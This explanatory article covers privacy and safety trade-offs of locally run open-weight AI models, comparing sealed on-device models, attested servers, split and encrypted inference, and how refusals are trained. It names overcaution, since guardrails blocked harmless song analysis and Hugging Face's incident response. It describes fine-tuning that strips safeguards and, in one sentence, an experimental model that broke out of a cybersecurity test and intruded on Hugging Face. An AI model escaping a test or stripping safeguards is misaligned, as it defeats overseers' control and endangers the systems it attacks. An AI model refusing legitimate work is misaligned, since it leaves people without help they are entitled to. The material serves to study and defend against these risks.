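# Private, locally run AI models that refuse dangerous requests, and the trade-off with openness

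## Why refusals are harder to keep when the user holds the model

A private, locally run AI model is a language model that runs on hardware its user controls, such as a laptop or a hospital's own server. The user's questions and the model's answers can stay on that machine, which matters to anyone who handles medical records or wants to keep a question private. Most people instead connect over a network to hosted models, which run on a provider's servers.

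Developers train both hosted and locally run models to refuse all or part of a request when the answer could enable harm, such as by helping someone make a weapon. On a hosted model, refusal is one of several safeguards, and the provider runs them all. Someone who downloads a model decides which other safeguards to run with it, if any, and can change the model itself. This control gives them privacy and independence, but it also lets them undo the model's refusals.

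### What the weights are

A language model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), describes the weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. A computer sets them during training by repeatedly running the model on examples and adjusting the numbers until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants.

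Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The model processes trillions of fragments of text and learns to predict which fragment comes next, picking up grammar, facts and a good deal of science in the process. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Inference is the use of the trained model to generate text. The program takes the user's text, uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Inference does not change the weights.

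A trained refusal is a tendency to decline certain kinds of request, stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, rather than a separate check like a password prompt in ordinary software. Developers add it late, after the model has already learned a great deal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find this knowledge hard to remove afterwards. Teaching a model to decline a question usually leaves the answer in the model. Developers train refusals through fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also do.

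### Open and closed weights, local and hosted models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" is a stricter term, though journalists and companies often use it for open-weight models too. An open-source model also comes with its training code, data and documentation, under terms that let people use, study, change and share it.

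*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a developer can release a model, from most closed to most open. The developer may keep the model private, offer it only through an app, let other software send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. The more open options release the weights, sometimes with data and code, and sometimes under a licence that restricts use. Meta's Llama models have downloadable weights, but they are not usually considered open source because they have restrictive licences and come without training code. For refusals, releasing the weights matters most, because a person who has them can modify the model without the data or training code.

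Whether a model is open-weight is separate from whether it runs locally. OpenAI notes on its help page that its open-weight gpt-oss models run either on infrastructure the user controls or through hosting providers. Someone who uses gpt-oss through a provider has no more privacy than the provider grants. A manufacturer can also put a model on a device and keep its weights closed. This distinction affects how to read popularity figures. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter passes requests on to hosted models, so the figure shows demand for open-weight models but is little evidence of how many people run one at home.

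Open-weight models are also no longer far behind closed ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

### The safeguards of a hosted model

A hosted provider controls access to the weights and can intervene at many points. Bengio and colleagues list the hardware, the user's conduct, the input and output text, the model's internal computations and its written reasoning. A provider who sees something alarming can log it, block it or shut the system down. The table below lists the main safeguards and what happens to each when the developer releases the weights.

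| Safeguard | On a hosted model | Once the user has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Part of the model; the user can try to talk around them | Still in the weights, until someone changes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them on every exchange | The user chooses whether to run any |
| Account checks | The provider can verify users and ban them | A download site may ask who is downloading; nobody checks who uses the copy |
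| Monitoring | The provider can look for patterns of misuse | The developer cannot see what happens on the user's machine |
| Updates | One repair reaches everyone | A repair reaches those who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | The provider can stop the service or restore an older version | Download sites can remove the files; existing copies go on working |

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. They have some standing to say so, because the framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights. But the statement is incomplete because, as they note elsewhere in the framework, whatever a model never learned in pretraining also stays missing after release.

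When it released gpt-oss, OpenAI similarly warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. In some settings, businesses building on gpt-oss would have to add their own safeguards to match those around OpenAI's hosted products.

When a model runs on a user's own computer, its developer cannot stop misuse, ban accounts, use what it learns from cases to strengthen the safeguards, or pass intelligence to others, as it can with a model it hosts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from fraud to surveillance and biological misuse. In each case Anthropic stopped the activity, used what it had learned to strengthen its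 safeguards and, where appropriate, passed intelligence to authorities and other companies. Fox Business, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* (2026), reported that the company banned the accounts behind five cases of advanced biological research with possible weapons applications.

The same cases show the limits of hosting. Many of these people got useful work from the model before anyone stopped them. One attacker operated for about three weeks with a stolen access key to an AI service, and a stolen key gets around any check on who owns the account. Anthropic's cases also include only the misuse it noticed. Hosting doesn't fully protect the trained refusals either. Casper and colleagues note that several studies weakened a model's safeguards through the provider's own fine-tuning service. Hosting gives a provider more chances to catch a dangerous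 request and a way to respond afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the provider will do either.

### Two requests, two routes

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines their doctor prescribed are safe to take together. With a hosted model, the question goes to the provider's servers, along with whatever the person has revealed about their health. One filter may check the question and another the model's answer, and the provider may keep a record under the person's account. The person usually gets a useful reply, but occasionally a filter or the model mistakes the question for a harmful one and refuses it, which is called an over-refusal. With a local model, the question stays on the person's machine, and the model answers without an internet connection, though perhaps less well if it is small.

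Suppose a user asks a hosted model for help making a biological weapon. An input filter may block the request before the model responds. If it doesn't, the model may refuse, and if the model starts to answer, an output filter may cut it off. If all three fail, the provider can still find the exchange later, ban the account and adjust the filters for everyone. This arrangement, which engineers call defence in depth, doesn't require any layer to be perfect.

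An open-weight model running on a person's own computer without added filters has only one layer of protection, the refusals trained into it. It may well decline a dangerous request, but the person can keep rewording the request without anyone monitoring the attempts. They can also change the weights or look for a copy that someone else has already changed. If the refusals fail, whether the model can provide useful help depends on its pretraining.

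Guardrails cannot always distinguish a legitimate request from a dangerous one. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public library of open-weight models, was investigating an intrusion into its own systems. Hall writes that the intruder was an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first sent the attack logs to leading hosted models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then analyzed the logs on its own infrastructure with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which kept the attacker data and stolen credentials in-house. SC Media reported that the company now advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

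This is a clear example of the tension. Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose, and local control of the model helped by keeping the data in-house and removing the provider's guardrails. An attacker with the same logs and the same model would have had both advantages.

### Why released weights are hard to manage

Casper and colleagues trace the difficulty to several properties of open-weight models. The first is that anyone running the model can leave off safeguards that are separate from the weights, such as filters. Tse and colleagues still think developers should publish filters alongside a model, because they prevent accidents and deter people with little skill.

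Changing the weights takes more effort, but many people have done it. Casper and colleagues found thousands of open-weight text models that people had fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They report that modified image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make tampering harder.

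Releasing a model for download is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If OpenAI had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, which users can download, it could have published a corrected model and asked people to switch, but it could not have recalled the copies they already had. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from download sites a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a motivated one can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

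Developers have a reason to go slowly because they can always release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once published. Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Copies can also spread across borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

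Once copies of a model are out, the developer has no central point from which to monitor them, so it cannot verify users, look for patterns of abuse or enforce a usage policy. Tracing the spread is even harder, because an open-weight model often passes between many people, sometimes in different countries. Each may fine-tune and republish it, and any of them can introduce a harmful behaviour. When something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. Researchers also struggle to weigh the benefits of a release against its harms, because they do not know who uses these models or for what. Monitoring local models closely enough to fix these problems would take away the privacy their users wanted, unless users chose to report what they do.

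### Three kinds of user

Whether a refusal needs to withstand all this depends on who is using the model. Tse and colleagues sort users by their means into four tiers, from ordinary users, who do not modify weights, to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. For judging refusals, it helps to sort users by purpose as well, which gives three types.

Ordinary users run the model unmodified. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. For these users, the trained refusals stay in place even when the model runs locally, and can still prevent a good deal of harm, including harm from requests made in ignorance or on impulse. Over-refusal also mostly affects ordinary users, and a model that too often declines harmless questions gives people a reason to look for an altered copy.

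Developers who modify a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its refusals without meaning to, because fine-tuning on ordinary, innocent data can erode safety training. Such a developer might be a programmer teaching a model a language its maker neglected, or a hospital adapting one to its own needs. *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, from the University of Waterloo, lists hospitals among the organizations that fine-tune open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often fail to flag the change, so the hospital may offer its staff a model that it wrongly believes to be as cautious as the original.

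Determined misusers will work to get a dangerous answer, but what they can achieve varies. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from altering them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models, such as those that fit on a laptop, are easier to alter but generally less capable. Misusers also do not have to alter a model themselves, because once a skilled team has stripped its safeguards and published the result, people with no technical skill can download it and run it like any other.

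## Where a private assistant can run, and who can change it

People can keep their questions private without holding model weights they can edit. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together could ask an open-weight model on a laptop or a closed model built into a phone. They could also send the question to a server that proves to the phone which software it runs, or to one that computes on data it cannot read. These designs differ in who can read the prompt, who can alter the model, whether anyone can enforce a refusal, and whom the user has to trust.

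### Open weights on the user's own machine

When the user types the question, the program running the model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through the model's layers, which are successive blocks of calculation, to produce the answer one token at a time. The model's publisher never receives the question.

A user who runs the assistant on their own computer can read and change the weights, the standing instructions that the program places before each conversation, and any filter, so nobody else can enforce a refusal. The user still has to trust the makers of the program and the operating system, and whoever prepared that copy of the weights. Inspecting the weights offers limited protection, because nobody can tell from reading billions of numbers whether someone has trained a hidden behaviour into them.

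### What running a model locally does not protect

Running a model locally keeps the computation of its answers private, but the software around the model can still send parts of the conversation elsewhere.

Many assistants let the model call tools, which are other programs such as a calendar or a web search. Apple's software for developers lets an app connect the phone's own model to an online database. If a local model searches the web for two medicines, the search company receives the query and the user's network address. Tools also affect refusals, because a search can bring back dangerous material that the model never learned.

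The app that passes a prompt to the model can also read the prompt, and may send usage reports (telemetry) to its developer. Luciq, which sells app-monitoring tools, is building one for on-device AI. Shehata (2026) writes in *Android On-Device AI* that the tool will link the model's performance to crashes and to session replays, which reconstruct what a user did in the app. Whether a prompt appears in a replay depends on what the app's developer chooses to hide.

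Downloading a model shows the hosting site which model someone chose and their network address, but not what they later ask it. Chat programs often save conversations on disk, where anyone who unlocks the laptop can read them, and a backup service may copy those files to a company's servers. Malicious software on a device can read a question as the user types it, wherever the model runs.

Fine-tuning a model on personal data can leave some of that data in its weights. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) cites research showing that language models memorise parts of their training text and that suitable prompts can extract it. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters, the model may reproduce a patient's name and diagnosis for anyone who uses it or obtains a copy, even if the clinic keeps its computer offline.

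Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits this kind of leak. It requires that training would have produced nearly the same model if any one patient's letters had been missing. Let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two collections of letters that differ only in one patient's letters. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

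P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a patient's letters can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%, plus a very small allowance called δ (delta). Trainers usually meet the condition by capping how far each patient's letters can move the weights at each step, then adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially when there is little training data.

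Differential privacy suits the clinic better than it suits someone who fine-tunes a model on only their own diary. It limits how much a model depends on any one person's data, so the diarist's model would learn almost nothing from the diary. The diarist has to keep the weights private instead.

### A closed model sealed inside a phone

Google's Gemini Nano is a small closed model that runs on Android phones. Google (2026) reports that more than 140 million devices can use it. Apps send their prompts to AICore, a part of Android that holds and runs the model, instead of loading the weights themselves. According to *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024), AICore checks the prompt against safety filters, runs the model on the phone's own processor, checks the answer and returns it to the app. It handles each request separately and keeps no record of the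 prompt or the answer.

AICore also follows the rules of Private Compute Core, Android's protected environment for sensitive data. It has no direct internet access and fetches new models through a separate open-source app. It can communicate with only a short list of system components, and Google can change that list only through a full Android update. These rules let a keyboard suggest replies without reading the conversation, because isolated code reads the messages and gets suggestions from Gemini Nano. But an ordinary app that writes its own prompt can still read and store it, so the user has to trust that app as well as Google.

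Google controls the weights, including small add-on sets that adapt the model to particular apps. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, phones update the model in the background and keep the old version for up to three days in case the new one fails. Google can therefore fix a weak refusal on phones people already own, but it has to learn of the weakness without reading conversations, since AICore does not store them.

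Apple builds closed models into its devices in much the same way. The current family, which Apple developed with Google, has five models. Two run on the device, and one of those has three billion parameters. Apps reach the on-device text model through an interface that Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documents. According to WWDC Notes, a site that summarises sessions from Apple's developer conference, the system automatically screens instructions, prompts and tool calls for harmful content, then screens the answer. If a request fails a check, the app receives an error.

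An app's developer cannot simply leave these checks out, as someone running an open-weight model can. But a sealed model's weights are still stored on the user's device, and a skilled person may be able to extract them. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) says it is unclear how a company could put a model on a device without leaking it. The paper proposes hardware locking, which makes a copied model inconvenient to use on unauthorised hardware. One method stops the model from working properly after quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller device. Another ties the calculation to traits of a particular chip, such as how many clock cycles it takes to do arithmetic.

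Clifford and Saravanan found that locking a model to specific devices adds negligible overhead, but it deters copying without preventing it. Someone able to make major adjustments to the model can still use it elsewhere. Casper and colleagues describe a stricter version in which secure hardware certifies that a model may run on it. They expect this version to be limited to niche uses and out of reach for some smaller developers because it needs specialised hardware. A lock controls only where a model runs, so it supports refusals indirectly, by keeping the weights on devices whose software applies the filters.

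*Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes Gemma 4, an open model from Google, as the foundation of the sealed Gemini Nano 4. A determined user whose phone assistant refuses a request may therefore not need to break the seal, because they can download Gemma 4 and alter that instead. Sealing mostly benefits ordinary users, whose assistants keep refusing dangerous requests, and app developers, who might otherwise weaken the refusals by accident.

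### A server that proves what it is running

Phones can run only fairly small models, so Apple and Google send harder requests to larger models on servers. Users of a conventional provider have to trust its promises about what data it keeps. Apple and Google also use attestation, cryptographic proof of which software a server is running, so the phone can check the server before sending it a request.

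Attestation relies on a chip in the server that holds a secret key, which the chip's maker installed at the factory. As the server starts up, the chip records a digest of each piece of software. A digest is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the digests with its key. The phone verifies the signature and compares the digests with those of approved software. If they match, the phone encrypts the prompt so that only approved servers can decrypt it. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of faults, so outside experts still need to examine it.

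The server must also hide the prompt from the people who operate it. In part of Google's system, a feature of AMD's processors does this (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The processor encrypts memory in segments, and only the virtual machine using a segment can read it. A virtual machine is an isolated computer that software creates inside a physical one. Google runs the physical machine but cannot read the encrypted segments.

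Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how a request travels from a phone to one of Google's larger Gemini models. A separate server authenticates the phone and gives it an anonymous token, which lets Google limit the number of requests without attaching a name to them. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. The phone then opens an encrypted connection to an attested server, which passes the prompt to other servers after they have all verified one another's software. The system discards the user's data when the session ends.

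When Google released the system in November 2025, outsiders could check only part of this. Google published digests of its server software and commissioned an outside audit. But a Google service examined the servers and issued the key that phones look for, so users had to trust Google to run that service honestly. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Apple introduced its equivalent, *Private Cloud Compute*, in 2024. It requires servers to use personal data only to fulfil the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even for debugging, and Apple's own staff must never be able to see it. According to Apple's security guide, which the tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces, the servers have no administrator interfaces that might expose user data, and attackers should be unable to target a particular person.

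In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only software Apple has approved. For components that could leak data, the proof must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor is not enough to fake it. Apple promised to publish all the software for inspection and to give researchers access to live servers.

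The expansion was still a preview, with some protections due over the summer. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), which includes an Ernst & Young audit, covers controls over how Apple sets up these servers. The period it covers ends in April 2026, before Apple announced the expansion.

Both companies can enforce refusals on these servers because they hold the weights and decide which filters run beside them. Google's *Private AI Compute* presents the privacy protections as an addition to its existing AI safeguards. Users and app developers cannot correct the filters' errors. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer reports that Private Cloud Compute often blocked harmless analysis of songs, and that identical requests sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The advice in the thread is to report the problem to Apple, and the developer could do nothing else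 but wait for a fix. A few complaints are little evidence of how common such over-refusals are.

A company that runs an assistant on attested servers can do much less monitoring than an ordinary hosted provider. If it cannot read requests or link them to a person, it cannot notice that someone has asked for the same dangerous thing in many different ways, or ban them for it. It could add code that reports dangerous requests, but this would break the promise of privacy, and researchers could find the reporting code in the published software.

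The company can still update filters for everyone, limit the number of requests and withdraw a model. Google also allows for anonymous statistics with differential privacy, which could in principle show a rise in refused requests without revealing who made them.

### Splitting the model between device and server

Split inference divides a model's layers between the user's device and a server. The device turns the question into tokens and runs the first few layers. It sends the resulting lists of numbers, called activations, to the server, which runs the much larger remaining part of the model. This keeps the text itself off the server without putting the whole model on the device.

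Activations can reveal a user's prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost any model of the usual design, different prompts produce different activations. Someone with the activations and the weights can therefore recover the exact prompt in principle. Fan and Wang tested this with a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. The server searched for an input that would produce the activations it had received. Across ten models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, it recovered on average between 92% and 99.9% of the tokens in users' prompts. One of the two test sets was made up of medical questions that patients had asked doctors.

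Running more layers on the device makes prompts somewhat harder to recover. In a small test in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a simple attack recovered about 59% of tokens when the device ran two layers and about 35% when it ran eight. The results varied by around 10% between runs. Fan and Wang also made prompts harder to recover by adding carefully directed noise to the activations, which slightly lowered answer quality.

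In the arrangement Fan and Wang studied, the server chooses each token of the answer, so it can read the answer without any attack. It can also filter the answer or stop serving the user. Moving the last layers onto the device as well would hide more of the answer from the server but make filtering harder.

Casper and colleagues see splitting a model between a user's device and a server mainly as a way to test a release before publishing all the weights, since the user can alter only the local layers. They warn that attackers can easily rebuild a small missing part of a model, and that researchers do not yet understand how the difficulty of doing so grows with the model's size. The device and server must also exchange data for every token, which slows the answer.

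### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption hides the prompt properly, because the server computes on it without ever decrypting it. Let Enc and Dec stand for encryption and decryption, and let f be the calculation the model performs. The server receives Enc(x) and applies f*, a version of f that works on encrypted numbers, so that

Dec(f*(Enc(x))) ≈ f(x).

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Themis, a system that runs a model on encrypted questions. The user's device converts the question into numbers and encrypts them with a key that only the device holds. The server, which has the unencrypted weights, runs the model on the encrypted question and returns an encrypted result for the device to decrypt. This reveals the prompt's length to the server but not its content. The result is approximate because CKKS, the encryption scheme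 most such systems use, works with rounded numbers.

This protection makes the calculation extremely slow. CKKS can add and multiply encrypted numbers and shift their positions, so engineers have to replace the model's other functions with polynomials that approximate them. Each multiplication also uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation. The server has to restore that capacity many times, using a slow operation called bootstrapping.

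In March 2026 Casper and colleagues wrote that existing systems could in practice handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Newer results exceed that limit. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds, using one Nvidia H100 processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a prompt of that length to 95 seconds on the same type of processor, and to 22 seconds on eight processors of another type.

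Those times cover only reading the prompt. Writing the answer takes much longer, because the model produces tokens one at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B, so a 200-token answer could take about five and a half hours. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports speeds 1.4 to 2 times as high, at which the same answer would still take hours.

Other reported times are longer. The system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), which runs the whole generation process on the server, took 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a far smaller model from 2019. For Llama-3-8B, the projected bootstrapping time is about 26 minutes per token, even with a short prompt. Encrypted inference now works on models large enough to be useful, but it is too slow for conversation.

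A server that cannot read a request can still refuse it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, ran safety filters on encrypted prompts and on the model's encrypted internal calculations. The filter produces an encrypted number g, close to 1 for a safe request and close to 0 for a harmful one. If Y is the model's answer and R is a prepared refusal, the server returns

gY + (1 − g)R,

plus some noise that hides any trace of a suppressed answer. The user decrypts either the answer or the refusal, and the server never learns which one it sent.

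The encrypted filters made the same decision as the unencrypted versions 99.7% of the time, but encryption does not improve a weak filter. Six kinds of attempt to talk the model into a harmful answer succeeded an average of 11.0% of the time without a filter and 7.1% with the best one. Running that filter separately took about 140 extra gigabytes of memory, while sharing memory between the filter and the model halved the number of requests the system could handle at once.

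Encrypted inference keeps users' words private from the server, as long as the encryption and their own device are sound. Users must still trust the server to run the model it promised, because Fan and colleagues and Min and colleagues both assume that the server follows the agreed procedure.

Casper and colleagues also mention the reverse use of encryption, in which a developer releases an encrypted model and keeps the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it. The developer could then control how people use the model, but users would have to send the developer their prompts, so the assistant would not be private.

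### Privacy without the power to modify

Privacy depends on who can read the prompt, and how firmly a model refuses depends on who can change it and its filters. A phone can keep a question about medicines on the device with either Gemma 4 or the sealed Gemini Nano 4, but its owner can remove the refusals only from Gemma 4. Someone who mainly wants to keep medical questions private may therefore lose little by choosing a sealed model.

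Others would lose a good deal, because the owner of a sealed model cannot correct a filter that blocks harmless requests, teach the model a language its maker neglected, or keep an older version that worked better for them. Hugging Face needed a model without a provider's guardrails to analyze the attack on its systems, and a sealed assistant might have refused that work as the hosted models did.

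A company can allow some inspection of its system without giving up control. Apple's plan to publish its server software would let researchers check its privacy claims, but an iPhone will not send data to a server running a version that researchers have changed. The table compares the designs and lists split and encrypted computation separately because they protect the prompt in very different ways.

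| Design | Who can read the prompt | Who can alter the model | Can anyone enforce a refusal? | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the user's machine | The user and software with access to the conversation | The user | No | The makers of the program and operating system, and whoever prepared the weights |
| Closed model sealed in a phone | The user and usually the app that sent the prompt | Google or Apple | Yes, unless someone breaks the seal | Google or Apple, and the app |
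| Attested server | The user and usually the app; the design shuts out the company's staff | The company | Yes, but with little monitoring | The company, the chip makers and the experts who check the software |
| Model split between device and server | The user, and often the server by reconstruction | The company; the user can change only the local layers | Yes, while the user cannot rebuild the server's part | The server's operator |
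| Encrypted computation on a server | The user | The company | Yes, with filters that work on encrypted data | The encryption, and the server to run the promised model |

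## How refusals are trained into a small model

An open-weight model without filters relies on its trained refusals, which developers usually add in stages. They write a policy, collect requests the model should refuse and similar ones it should answer, and fine-tune the model on good responses to both. Then they train it further to make better responses more likely than worse ones. The main difficulty is that dangerous and harmless requests often use the same words.

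### Deciding what to refuse

A refusal policy usually lets a model discuss a dangerous subject in general terms but forbids instructions that someone could act on. A model might explain how a nerve agent affects the body and which treaty bans it, yet refuse to help anyone produce it. Training a model to refuse the whole subject would be easier, but it would turn away medical students and others with good reasons to ask.

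Developers need a workable test to separate general explanation from actionable detail. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, a study of refusals in biology, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used three AI judges to check answers for procedures, conditions, quantities, materials or details specific to a biological agent. An answer counted as actionable if any judge found any of these. By this test, a wrong answer can still be dangerous because it may contain usable details alongside the mistake.

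The purpose of a request matters too. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who runs an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst first asks for a summary of public reports on a chemical plant accident, which is ordinary work. The analyst then asks how to cause such an accident, presenting the request as a training exercise. The model itself has to answer the first request and decline the second. People disagree about who should set these limits for everyone else, but a developer has to set them before training can start.

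### Collecting examples and fine-tuning

Developers gather harmful requests from specialists who try to provoke bad answers, from records of misuse, and from other models that generate variations. They also need harmless requests that look similar, such as questions about how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. If every training example with the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse because of the word, even when the request is harmless.

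Each request then needs a model answer, which a person or another AI model writes according to the policy. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainers adjust the weights to make these answers more probable. For a request x and a model answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, they reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss falls as those probabilities rise. It has the same form for a refusal as for any other text, so the model learns to decline a request the same way it learns to write a summary.

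An early experiment showed that a small model can learn to refuse from few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's first LLaMA model on 20,000 general instructions. Without safety examples, it gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that they checked by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests to the training data, with safe responses written by GPT-3.5, most of them refusals. A few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the training set, made the model much safer and barely changed its scores on general tests.

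Adding more safety examples made the model overcautious. With 2,000, it refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The wording of the examples also affected how well the training carried over. When they were questions, such as how to break into a house, the model still complied more often with harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left out skilled attempts to get round the refusals, so their result applies to people who ask directly.

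### Training on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good answers but no bad ones. Preference training shows it both, pairing a preferred answer with a rejected one for the same request. When the request is dangerous, the preferred answer declines and the rejected one complies. The training also includes harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, where the preferred answer helps and the rejected one refuses.

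Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model on these pairs directly. Let y⁺ be the preferred answer to request x, and y⁻ the rejected one. The trainers reduce the loss

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ) ].

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the set of weights that the trainers are adjusting, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the whole answer y to request x.
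- π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.
- β is a positive number that the trainers choose, which controls how far the model moves from the reference.
- σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E means the average over all the pairs in the training data, and log is the natural logarithm.

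Each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of refusing a dangerous request and halves the probability of the harmful answer. The loss for that pair falls to about 0.626 with β = 0.1 and to about 0.405 with β = 0.5. With a larger β, a smaller change is therefore enough to reach the same loss, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

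The loss rewards only the gap between the two answers. If the refusal is preferred in every pair, the model can reduce its loss by refusing requests of every kind more often. Trainers avoid this by including enough pairs in which the helpful answer is preferred.

Scale AI's work on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model from Nvidia, shows what the separate stages can add. The company measured the results with its own test, FORTRESS. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 expert-written prompts, each with its own marking scheme, meant to draw out answers dangerous to public safety or national security. According to Scale Labs, every dangerous prompt has a harmless counterpart that tests for over-refusal.

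Scale AI first fine-tuned the model on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, which lowered its risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages, including direct preference optimization (DPO), lowered the score to 15.3, but the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that deliberately resemble dangerous ones rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. It would refuse everyday questions far less often. Scale AI built both the training data and the test, so the gain might be smaller on someone else's test.

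This kind of training can be cheap. Scale AI also trained a larger Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, not to sort people by guessed traits such as religion. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and trainers reward the better ones. After training, the model declined 59% of requests to do so, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. The training took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186.

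### Reasoning about the policy and helping in part

A model trained only to imitate refusals may handle new kinds of requests badly. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. First, a model receives the policy with each request and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the trainers keep the good ones. They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the relevant rule without being shown it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that still has access to the policy.

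The Nemotron results suggest that reasoning before answering reduces risk. Before Scale AI's training, Lightning's risk score was 25.8 with reasoning and 56.4 without it. Afterwards the scores were 15.3 and 38.1. But reasoning takes time, especially on a laptop or phone, and a user may switch it off just to get faster answers. The user of a local model can also usually read its reasoning, so a model that refuses in its final answer may already have revealed dangerous details while reasoning.

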